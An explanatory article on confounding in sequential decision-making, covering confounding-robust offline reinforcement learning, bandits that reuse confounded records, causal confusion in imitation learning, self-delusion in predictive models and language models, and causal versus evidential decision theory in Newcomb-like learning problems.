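For kidney stones, w might be how much of the stone is left a day after the operation. The formula requires that the treatment affects recovery only through this remnant, and that no hidden cause affects both the choice of treatment and the remnant. Stone size affects both, so the method would fail unless someone had recorded the size, and then the method would be unnecessary.

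### Sequences of actions

Many agents choose a series of actions, and confounding can then distort both the immediate reward and what the action seems to lead to. The one-step estimates of algorithms such as DQN rest on the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) | s, do(a)]

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An offline learner has to average over the records in which the other agent took action a. If that agent had hidden reasons for its choice, both r and s′ may be unrepresentative. Bootstrapping then passes any error back to the value of every earlier action that leads to s.

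Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the equation with one for a lower bound L on the value of the best policy:

L(s, a) = P(a | s) × (E[r | s, a] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ L(s′, a′)) + (1 − P(a | s)) × (r_min + γ min_s′ max_a′ L(s′, a′))

The part multiplied by P(a | s) covers the cases in which the other agent took the action and treats them in the usual way. For the remaining cases, the equation assumes the lowest possible reward, r_min, followed by the worst possible situation. With a single step and r_min = 0, this gives the same lower bound as before, 0.39 for treatment A.

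Suppose a patient has two appointments, and the only reward is 1 for recovery after the second. At the first appointment, doctors give a certain treatment half the time, and 90% of the patients who receive it are stable at the second while 10% are worse. At the second appointment, doctors again give the most successful treatment half the time, and it works for 80% of the stable patients and 20% of the others. If we treat these rates as causal effects, the first treatment has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The lower bounds at the second appointment are 0.4 for stable patients and 0.1 for the others, so the lower bound at the first is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.24.

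Even this low figure depends on the assumption that new, independent hidden influences act at every step. An undiagnosed illness that persists between appointments would violate it. Bareinboim and colleagues use the whole history of situations and actions to derive bounds that allow for persistent hidden causes. In their two-stage example, one treatment leads to a certain condition with a true probability of 0.475. The other agent gave this treatment in only about 21% of the relevant cases, so the bounds run from 0.10 to 0.89. For a treatment given in 98% of the relevant cases, they run from 0.419 to 0.434, close to the true value of 0.426. After two stages, the bounds on some average outcomes extend nearly from 0 to 1.

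A policy's value can still be calculated exactly from some confounded sequences, but the recorded history at each step has to block every back-door path from the action to the reward. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, hidden causes influence both the actions and the situations, but the recorded first situation blocks every such path, so the records give the correct value of the policy, 0.9. This method requires a correct causal graph. The usual alternative is to assume that no hidden confounders exist, which Bareinboim and colleagues observe is hard to justify unless someone randomised the actions.

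Li and colleagues also built their lower bound into a version of DQN. For each recorded step, the program updates the value of the action taken in the usual way and updates the values of all other actions towards the worst case. They tested it on the game Pong, using records from a skilled agent that saw the whole screen. The learner could not see the opponent or the score. The skilled agent hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the records than they were. The new program learned to aim for the corners and did about as well as the agent it had learned from, while ordinary DQN learned no effective policy from the same records. Over twelve Atari games altered in this way, the new program consistently outperformed ordinary DQN.

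These results probably overstate the harm from confounding. In Pong, a DQN agent with the same restricted view also failed when it learned from its own play, even though those records had no hidden confounder, so part of the difficulty must have come from the restricted view or the limited training. The lower bound can also make a learner too cautious, because it relies on worst-case assumptions about any action that the other agent seldom took, including good ones.

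### Using records to shorten later experiments

Bounds on action values may reduce the number of trials an agent needs, even when they don't show which of two actions is better. Bareinboim and colleagues study an agent that starts with another agent's records and then runs its own experiments. In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions without having to consider its situation.

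Their starting point is an algorithm called UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". Before trial number t, it gives each action the score

average reward so far + √(2 log t / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried that action. It then takes the action with the highest score. An action with few trials gets a large bonus, so the algorithm keeps returning to it until there is strong evidence that it is worse. The modified algorithm, UCB+, first calculates the no-assumption bounds from the records. If an action's score is above its upper bound, the algorithm lowers it to that bound, and if the score is below the lower bound, it raises it.

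In one simulation, the records contain two actions. The other agent took the first 20% of the time and always failed, although the action's true success rate is 40%. It took the second 80% of the time and succeeded in 12.5% of those cases, while the true rate is 10%. The upper bound on the second action's success rate is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.3. This is below the 40% rate that the learning agent can soon find by trying the first action, so it has almost no reason to try the second.

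Regret is the loss compared with always taking the better action. Over 10,000 trials, the theoretical upper limit on regret in this example is about 247 successes for UCB and 1.3 for UCB+, though actual losses may be much smaller. In the simulation, UCB+ settled on the better action almost immediately. In a second simulation, the true success rates were 40% and 30%, and the worse action had an upper bound of 0.5. The records made no difference there, and UCB+ performed like UCB. A program that pooled 5,000 confounded records with its own trials did worst. In the second simulation, it took until the end of the 10,000 trials to fully correct its estimates.

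The records help only if they contain enough failures of a bad action. The upper bound on an action's success rate is 1 minus the share of all records that are failures of that action. In the kidney-stone data, the 61 failures of B make up 9% of the 700 cases. That share would have to exceed 17% for B's upper bound to fall below A's 83% success rate. An agent testing the two operations itself would therefore save few trials by using these records.

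The same idea works for sequences of actions. In a simulated two-stage treatment, the upper bound for one inferior policy was 0.628, below the best policy's value of 0.676, and UCB+ lost less reward than UCB. With different settings, the upper bound was 0.988 and UCB+ did no better than UCB. The method depends on the records and the trials coming from the same population. If patients now differ from those in the records, a bound could be wrong, and because UCB+ always gives priority to the bounds, that error could keep the agent from the best treatment however many trials it runs.

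### Copying an expert

Some learners use records to copy another agent instead of estimating action values. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what an expert did from what the expert observed. It needs no reward, but it can also go wrong if the learner lacks some of the expert's information. Schulte and Poupart describe a self-driving car that learns from drivers who watch the tail lights of the car in front, but its records contain only positions and speeds.

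An extra input can also do harm, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the lamp, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Without the dashboard, it would have to learn from the road, for instance from pedestrians in front of the car. An imitator that relies on the lamp never starts braking when it drives by itself, because the lamp comes on only after it brakes.

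The usual test of accuracy would not reveal this. Suppose a driver brakes once in 100 video frames and keeps braking for ten of them. The rule "do whatever you did in the previous frame" is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it is right in 98% of the frames. But a car that follows this rule and starts out not braking will never brake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that training such an imitator on more observations can make it perform worse. It also reports the same confusion in rewards fitted to people's preferences.

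De Haan and colleagues found this problem in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Their remedy starts by learning policies for many hypotheses about which inputs the expert used. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible combinations, so a single network learns them all, using a mask that hides some of the inputs. The expert's data cannot show which mask is right, so the learner has to intervene, either by running the policy with different masks and comparing the returns or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. Running a policy that relies only on the lamp, for example, shows that it drives badly. De Haan and colleagues report that these interventions identified a suitable model and corrected the imitators' behavior.

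Running an imitator that may be faulty can be dangerous, and an expert's time is expensive. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that learns from demonstrations without running the imitator or consulting the expert further. Someone sets the starting conditions of each demonstration, for example by switching on the lamp while the road is clear. If the expert's choices do not depend on the lamp in those moments, the method hides it from the imitator. Under its assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. It may fail to hide some misleading inputs, but varying the starting conditions reduces the number it misses. In two simple simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm, the imitators did almost as well as ones for which the researchers had removed the misleading inputs by hand.

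Demonstrators can also add the necessary variation themselves. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, had each demonstrator take a random action with probability σ and otherwise follow its usual policy. The learner had to predict what happens next in three simulations where several agents must coordinate. Without the random actions, the learner can mistake the agents' hidden shared plan for a law of their environment. Its errors fell as σ rose, by up to a factor of about 100 when predicting the results of hostile policies. In real traffic, however, a driver who took random actions would endanger others.

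Ghosh also found that σ confounded the relationship between causal graphs and predictions. Across 1,240 trained models, those that had recovered a more accurate causal graph made better predictions, but both the graphs and the predictions improved with σ, and the association disappeared among models with the same σ. With the same data, a model without a graph predicted just as well, though a graph helped when the agents could see only part of their surroundings or when the layout changed. For the most part, then, the random actions improved the learner's predictions more than a method for finding causes did.

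### Comparing estimates with experiments

Researchers can measure the error in observational estimates when somebody has run an experiment on the same question, as is common in online advertising. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues used 15 experiments at Facebook, with 500 million observations of users. Each experiment withheld an advertiser's campaign from a randomly chosen control group. The researchers then set the control group aside and compared people who had seen the advertisements with people who could have seen them but had not, adjusting for many personal characteristics. Some estimates came close to the experimental result, but in half the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of about three, whichever method they used.

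In a larger study, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tested the statistical methods on 663 Facebook advertising experiments, with more than 5,000 recorded features per user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase in the experiments was 5%. Using machine learning to adjust for the features gave a median estimate of 24%, and comparing groups of similar users gave 64%. A likely reason is that Facebook's programs choose whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, and the recorded features did not fully capture the reasons for those choices.

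Observational estimates have done better in medicine. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) describes how the RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance records to imitate 32 randomised drug trials, matching each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed. The project's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results, and about two thirds fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because even two identical trials differ by chance.

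In the 16 cases where the records allowed a close match to the trial's design, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.53 in the other 16. Many of the comparisons were between two drugs for the same condition, so the patients in both groups had similar reasons for treatment. People who see an advertisement may have much less in common with people who don't. The difference between close and poor matches is less certain than the overall result because the researchers decided to compare them only after the main analysis. A poor match can also change the question, such as by including patients whom the trial would have excluded, so some of the disagreement may not be due to confounding.

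## Whether an agent's own choice counts as evidence

Someone who sees a surgeon choose open surgery can infer that the kidney stone is probably large, because the surgeon knew its size. It is less obvious what an agent should infer from its own choice. An action that depends only on a coin flip carries no information about hidden facts. But the agent may be copying someone who knew more than it does or acting on an inclination with hidden causes, or someone may have predicted its choice and prepared for it. In each of these cases, the action correlates with something the agent cannot see, but the right inference differs.

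### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) starts with an example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

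The model predicts the expert well. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, it infers

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

so P(prize | a = 1) = 1. This is correct, because the expert never fails.

Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by sampling from its own forecast, which gives each box a chance of ½. If it then puts its choice through the same formula, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, whichever box it picked. Half the time it will find a frog. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, so each location keeps its probability of ½:

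P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. The factor P(a | θ) in the first formula describes an expert who knew θ, but the model applies it to an action it chose without access to θ. Even with an expert who is right only 90% of the time, the model would assign probability 0.9 to getting the prize after its own random choice.

The correction depends on the causal graph. If someone waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the records would look the same, but opening box 1 would cause the prize to be there, so P(prize | do(a = 1)) would be 1.

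### How a wrong guess sustains itself

An agent that goes on acting might be expected to discover its mistake. After an action a and a result o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second formula leaves out the probability of the action and learns only from its result.

Ortega and colleagues compare the two in a simulation with five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model knows these figures but not which machine is best, and it imitates the expert for twenty rounds. The formulas give the following probabilities that machine 3 is the best one:

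| What has happened | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The model has picked machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| It has picked machine 3 and won | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| It has picked machine 3 and lost | 0.33 | 0.08 |

With the first formula, the model gives machine 3 a higher probability of being the best after losing on it than before playing it. Choosing machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by 6, because the expert picks the best machine six times as often as any other. Losing only divides those odds by 3, so each losing play doubles them. If the model keeps playing a bad machine, the probability it gives to that machine being the best can get close to 1.

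Ortega and colleagues show three runs with this formula, and in two of them the model settled on a wrong machine. In the three runs with the second formula, the model tried several machines first, and across the last five rounds of all three runs it picked the best machine 14 times out of 15. Six short runs only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation explains it.

The second formula also gives a rule for acting. The model draws one hypothesis about θ at random, according to its current probabilities, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This is Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for balancing exploration against reward. Ortega and colleagues derive it by treating the model's own past actions as interventions, though many people use it simply as a rule of thumb. Under broad conditions, the resulting policy converges to the expert's.

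### Training a model to disregard its own choices

Most models learn to predict the next item in a sequence directly, without computing these formulas, so Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals. The first, which they call factual teaching, applies to observations. The model predicts what will happen next, and its penalty depends on the probability it gave to what did happen.

Counterfactual teaching trains the model's choice of actions. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples and takes an action of its own. The expert, who can see θ, then names the action they would have taken, and the model's loss is −log P(expert's action). The sequence continues from the model's action, and the expert's answer is not added to it.

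In the slot-machine example, an expert who has played machine 3 once will play it again in the next round with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. A model trained on the expert's records will learn this probability and apply it to its own choices. Under counterfactual teaching, the model's first choice is independent of θ, so the expert names machine 3 afterwards only 20% of the time, averaged over results. The model therefore learns that having picked machine 3 is no reason to pick it again.

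Ortega and colleagues prove that a model trained this way learns the probabilities P(a | do(past actions), past observations), provided it is flexible enough to represent them. They report no experiment with the two signals. The method also needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can answer during training. A fixed set of demonstrations cannot replace the expert, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different θ. Adding more demonstrations does not solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues leave open.

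In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue that a model doesn't need the expert if it trains repeatedly on the results of its own actions. In records of the model's own play, picking box 1 precedes a prize only half the time, so the misleading correlation is gone. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent can trust its own trials if it has a record of everything its choices depended on.

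### Asking for a high return

Some agents use a predictive model to produce actions that fit a requested outcome. The Decision Transformer, a neural network of the same general kind as a language model, learns from sequences of situations, actions and returns. To make it act, a user enters a high return at the start, and the network produces the actions that usually accompany such a return.

Entering a desired return into the model is also an action, and Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on it can give the model false information about hidden facts. Suppose a gamble pays 10 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, conditions are good half the time, and a safe option always pays 6. In the records, agents choose between the two at random. Every return of 10 came from a gamble in good conditions, so a model asked for a return of 10 will always gamble. Because the request doesn't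 change the conditions, the model will earn 5 on average, less than the safe option pays.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, in a game of three rounds. In each round the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, but only a quarter of those go on to win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Therefore

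P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

An agent that asks the model for a win will start with a diamond only a third of the time. It would always win if it started with a diamond, because the model would then correctly predict diamonds in the later rounds. The first choice is too cautious because it reflects how the average player would have continued. Overall, the agent wins two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the random players. A larger model or more records of random play would not help, since the prediction is already correct.

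Training the agent on its own games helps. Games that start with a diamond always end in a win, and those that start with a heart do so half the time. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. The share of wins rises from 67% to 75%, 83% and 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in tasks where the reward is either 0 or 1, and report that Decision Transformers trained on simple games behaved as predicted. The proof does not cover the gamble, which can return 10. A model that always gambles will still get 10 in half its games, so a request for 10 will still make it gamble.

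### Self-delusion in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. People wrote most of its training text, and they often knew things they did not write down. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name an author usually know who it is, so once "Maxwell" is in the text, the model may continue as if the name were correct and add claims that fit it.

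Ortega and colleagues suggest that a model would have to learn two versions of each token, one for words someone else supplied and one for words it generated. Three yes-or-no items give 8 possible histories, but 64 if each item may be observed or generated. They also warn that training later models on generated text will confirm the first model's errors.

Self-delusion depends on a hidden fact that influenced the people or agents in the training data. If the model can observe that fact, it makes the same prediction whether an action is observed or set, and if its observations soon reveal the fact, the error becomes negligible. For example, if a user pastes in the first page of the paper, the model is unlikely to be wrong about the author. The error is most likely to persist when the input is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information. Douglas and colleagues also note that developers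 commonly turn language models into assistants by further training them on their own outputs, for instance with human feedback. They argue that this reduces the problem, although their proofs and experiments concern much simpler settings.

### An inclination with hidden causes

An agent that chooses by a random draw should not treat its choice as evidence. But people seldom choose at random, and their reasons for leaning towards an action may be connected with its outcome. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino that has studied its customers. The gamblers don't know it, but their preference between machine 1 and machine 2 depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The casino has built machines that detect both conditions and adjust their payouts. All four combinations of the two conditions are equally likely.

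| Gambler | Lights | Preferred machine | Wins on the preferred machine | Wins on the other machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober | Steady | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Steady | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so inspectors run a trial that assigns gamblers to machines at random. Half of them play the machine they prefer and half play the other one. Each machine pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and the casino passes. Yet a gambler who always plays the machine he is not inclined to play wins (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45% of the time. Someone who could see the lights and knew whether he was drunk could do no better.

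The inspectors' trial correctly measures what each machine pays on average, but it cannot help a gambler choose, because both machines average 30%. Watching the casino floor does not help either, since both machines pay 15% there. The useful information is the gambler's inclination, which is evidence about the hidden conditions, and the trial averages over it. If the inspectors had asked each gambler which machine he was about to play before sending him to a random one, they would have found that preferred machines paid 15% and the others 45%.

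Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore replace the usual rule, which picks the action with the highest E[Y | do(a)], with one that picks the action with the highest

E[Y_a | X = x]

This is the average payout that action a would produce for people who were about to take action x. They call the rule the regret decision criterion. When a equals x, plain observation gives the answer, because these people did what they were about to do. When there are only two actions, the other value follows from combining the records with the trial. Half of all gamblers prefer machine 1 and half machine 2, so if q is what machine 2 pays to those who prefer machine 1, then

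0.30 = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.15

and q is 0.45. With three or more actions there are too many unknowns for this calculation, and the agent has to randomise separately within each group of people who share an inclination.

They build the rule into Thompson sampling. The program keeps a tally of wins and losses for each of the four combinations of inclination and machine. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, only the tallies for following an inclination start with data from the observational records. The tallies for acting against it start empty, although the calculation above could supply an estimate if someone had also run a randomised trial.

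Over 1,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer times than always making the best choice would have. Choosing at random gives the same expected shortfall, 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30). Nearly all of the improvement came from recording the inclination as part of the situation, which reduced the shortfall to 11. Also using the observational records reduced it to about 1.

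In a second set of payouts, the two kinds of data rank the machines differently. Machine 1 wins 40% of the time for gamblers who choose it and machine 2 only 15%, but in a randomised trial the rates are 35% and 37.5%. Switching is again the best policy. Gamblers who prefer machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those who prefer machine 2 would win 30% on machine 1, so switching would win 45% of the time on average. An agent that relied on the trial and always played machine 2 would win 37.5%.

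If a program's inclination follows entirely from inputs it has recorded, knowing the inclination adds no information. An inclination is more useful when it reflects something missing from the record, such as a doctor's unexplained preference for one treatment. A program that advises the doctor could ask for that preference first. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, Skalnes (2022) proves graphical conditions under which knowing the inclination does not improve on the best ordinary policy, and extends the method to sequences of actions. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues also consider a trade-off between the best outcome and the agent's autonomy, meaning its freedom to act on its first intention.

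The 45% also depends on the casino not changing its machines. If gamblers began to act against their inclinations and the casino noticed, it could swap the payouts. An action's payout would then depend on the gamblers' policy as well as on the action.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about how to choose when someone has predicted the choice. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

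Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two main theories in the same notation. Let s be a hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box, and u(e) the utility of an outcome e, a number for how good the outcome is. Evidential decision theory picks the action with the highest

Σ_e P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

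Causal decision theory picks the action with the highest

Σ_e P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s)

The theories differ only in whether the agent counts its own action as evidence about the hidden state, and so uses P(s | a) rather than P(s). The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same difference as a requirement on the possible states, which must be probabilistically independent of the actions in the evidential theory and causally independent of them in the causal theory.

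Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the agent thinks about the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21% one-boxing.

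The evidential theory looks worse in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Half of the population is infected. When they meet a kitten, infected people pet it 80% of the time and uninfected people 20%. Petting is worth 1 and the illness −10. Since 80% of those who pet the kitten are infected, the evidential value of petting is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, compared with 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for not petting. But petting has no effect on whether someone is infected, so the causal values use the 50% infection rate for both choices. They are 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 for petting and 0.5 × (−10) = −5 for not petting.

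### The tickle defence and other replies

Defenders of evidential decision theory answer the toxoplasmosis problem by arguing that the parasite presumably works by giving people a wish to pet the kitten, and that an agent can notice this wish (the "tickle") before deciding. Suppose 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have the wish. An agent who feels it should conclude that the chance of infection is 0.8. After that, petting the kitten provides no further evidence of infection. The evidential value is now 0.8 × (−10) + 1 = −7 for petting and −8 for not petting, so an evidential agent pets the kitten too.

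The same reasoning helps the gambler in the casino. The agent's inclination provides the evidence, and the action adds none once the agent has taken the inclination into account. A comment on the essay *chocolate ice cream after all* supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. If everyone who follows a decision rule makes the same choice, that choice cannot correlate with any hidden cause among them. The general statistics came from people who chose in some other way, so applying them to oneself would repeat the error in the prize-or-frog problem.

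The defence works only if the agent can detect every route by which the hidden cause influences its decision. If the parasite distorted the agent's reasoning without producing a noticeable wish, some correlation would remain. *Egan and Agents* instead proposes that the agent look for a feature that matters to the outcome and correlates with the action but does not causally depend on it. The agent then holds that feature fixed while comparing actions, much like adjusting for a confounder. With the parasite held fixed, petting is better by 1 whether or not the parasite is present. But with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, two-boxing is better by $1,000, so by this test the evidential theory recommends the wrong choice in Newcomb's problem as well.

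Causal decision theorists face the objection that one-boxers end up richer. They can reply that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that the reward is already settled when the agent chooses. The opaque box is by then either full or empty, so anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind is $1,000 poorer than they could have been. Under the theory, an agent who can still influence the prediction has a causal reason to become a one-boxer.

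The case for evidential decision theory is strongest when an agent's choice would still be evidence even if its inclinations were known. *Can you control the past?* describes two identical copies of a deterministic program that receive exactly the same inputs and play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The copies cannot communicate, but they must make the same choice. An agent that ignores this connection because its choice does not cause its copy's choice will defect, and so will its copy. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard causal graphs omit such connections because they are logical, not causal.

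### Decisions made in sequence

An agent that acts more than once can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that this gives evidential decision theory two sequential versions. An action-evidential agent updates its beliefs only on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent also updates on what it would do later, including in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because setting future actions from outside gives no information about the hidden state.

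Their examples let the agent act before the main choice. In one, it can pay $300,000 to sign a contract with a $2,000 fine for two-boxing, and the predictor takes the contract into account. In another, it can look into the opaque box. In the third, it can visit a doctor, which lowers its payoff by 4, to have any parasite removed before the agent might meet a kitten.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
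| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| With a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| With a chance to look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | See doctor, don't pet | Skip doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet |

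The causal agent gives up $300,000 to bind itself to a choice that the evidential agents make without giving up any money. The evidential agents refuse a free look at the boxes' contents because they know they would then take both boxes, and they want to avoid being agents who do that.

The two evidential versions disagree about whether to see the doctor. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it might meet and counts this plan as a sign of good health, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5. An action-evidential agent does not yet have this evidence, so it values skipping the doctor at −4.3 and prefers to give up 4 units of utility for the visit. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers obtain, and by that standard neither theory does better in every case. This result depends on their assumption that the evidential agent cannot use the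 tickle defence.

### What trials teach in Newcomb's problem

A learning agent could play Newcomb's problem many times and learn from the results, which depend on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor anticipates each individual action with 99% accuracy, one-boxing will be followed by $990,000 on average and two-boxing by $11,000. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent which repeats actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems behaves as evidential decision theory recommends. This is because the average reward after an action estimates the expected utility given that action.

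In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a predictor that knows the agent's policy but cannot foresee its random choices. They consider this more realistic for software, because someone with the source code can work out the probabilities or estimate them by running the program repeatedly. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor draws its own sample from the agent's policy and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the sample is "one box". The box is then full with probability p, whatever the agent does. One-boxing therefore earns p million dollars on average, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

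| Chance of one-boxing, p | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Within each row, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Across rows, the policy of always taking one box pays the most. Both comparisons are causal. The first gives the effect of an action under a fixed policy, and the second gives the effect of adopting a policy that the predictor will respond to. An agent that estimates action values makes only the first comparison. As it learns that two-boxing pays more, it lowers p, its probability of one-boxing, and ends up with about $1,000 per round.

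Policy-gradient training has the same problem. The average return is J(p) = p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000), which rises by 999,000 per unit of p. The usual sampling estimate assumes that the agent's policy doesn't change what each action earns, so it includes only the difference between the two actions' payoffs, −1,000, and leaves out the 1,000,000 that comes from the predictor's response.

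Pooling records from different policies can make one-boxing look better. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.9 for 100 rounds and p = 0.1 for another 100, then pools the results. Most of its one-boxing took place while the opaque box was usually full, so one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. The policy influenced both the action and the box but is missing from the record, so the $639,000 difference does not measure the effect of the action, although it happens to favour the better policy.

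Bell and colleagues describe a similar situation with self-driving cars. A company could let its cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, without telling anyone. The trial might show that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little travel time. But if all the cars always drove carefully, other drivers would learn that the cars give way and would cut in front of them. The cars would then become slower and lose part of their safety advantage. Researchers have already reported people bullying timid self-driving cars. The randomised trial correctly measures the effect of driving carefully for one day, but the company needs to know what would happen if its cars always drove carefully.

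Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose reward comes from an overseer's calculation of how good an action was. The agent's behaviour in Newcomb-like problems can then depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own.

### Policies that an agent can settle on

Bell and colleagues use the philosophical concept of strong ratifiability to describe the policies that such learning can settle on. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available while that policy is in force. Always taking two boxes meets this condition, but always taking one box does not, because two-boxing under that policy would earn $1,001,000.

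"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if an agent's action values become accurate, it increasingly picks the action with the highest value, and its policy converges, then the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable. The result applies to Q-learning, which DQN is based on, and to related algorithms, provided that they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds smoothly to the policy. Such an agent cannot settle on one-boxing in the version with p. An agent that stops exploring only has to reach a weakly ratifiable policy, under which all the actions it actually takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action qualifies, so an agent could keep one-boxing if it stopped trying the alternative.

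Every environment that responds smoothly to the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has chosen where to wait by sampling the traveller's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. An ε-greedy agent can never settle on this policy because it always gives most of its probability to one city. When it favours Damascus, Death usually waits there, so Aleppo looks better and the agent switches.

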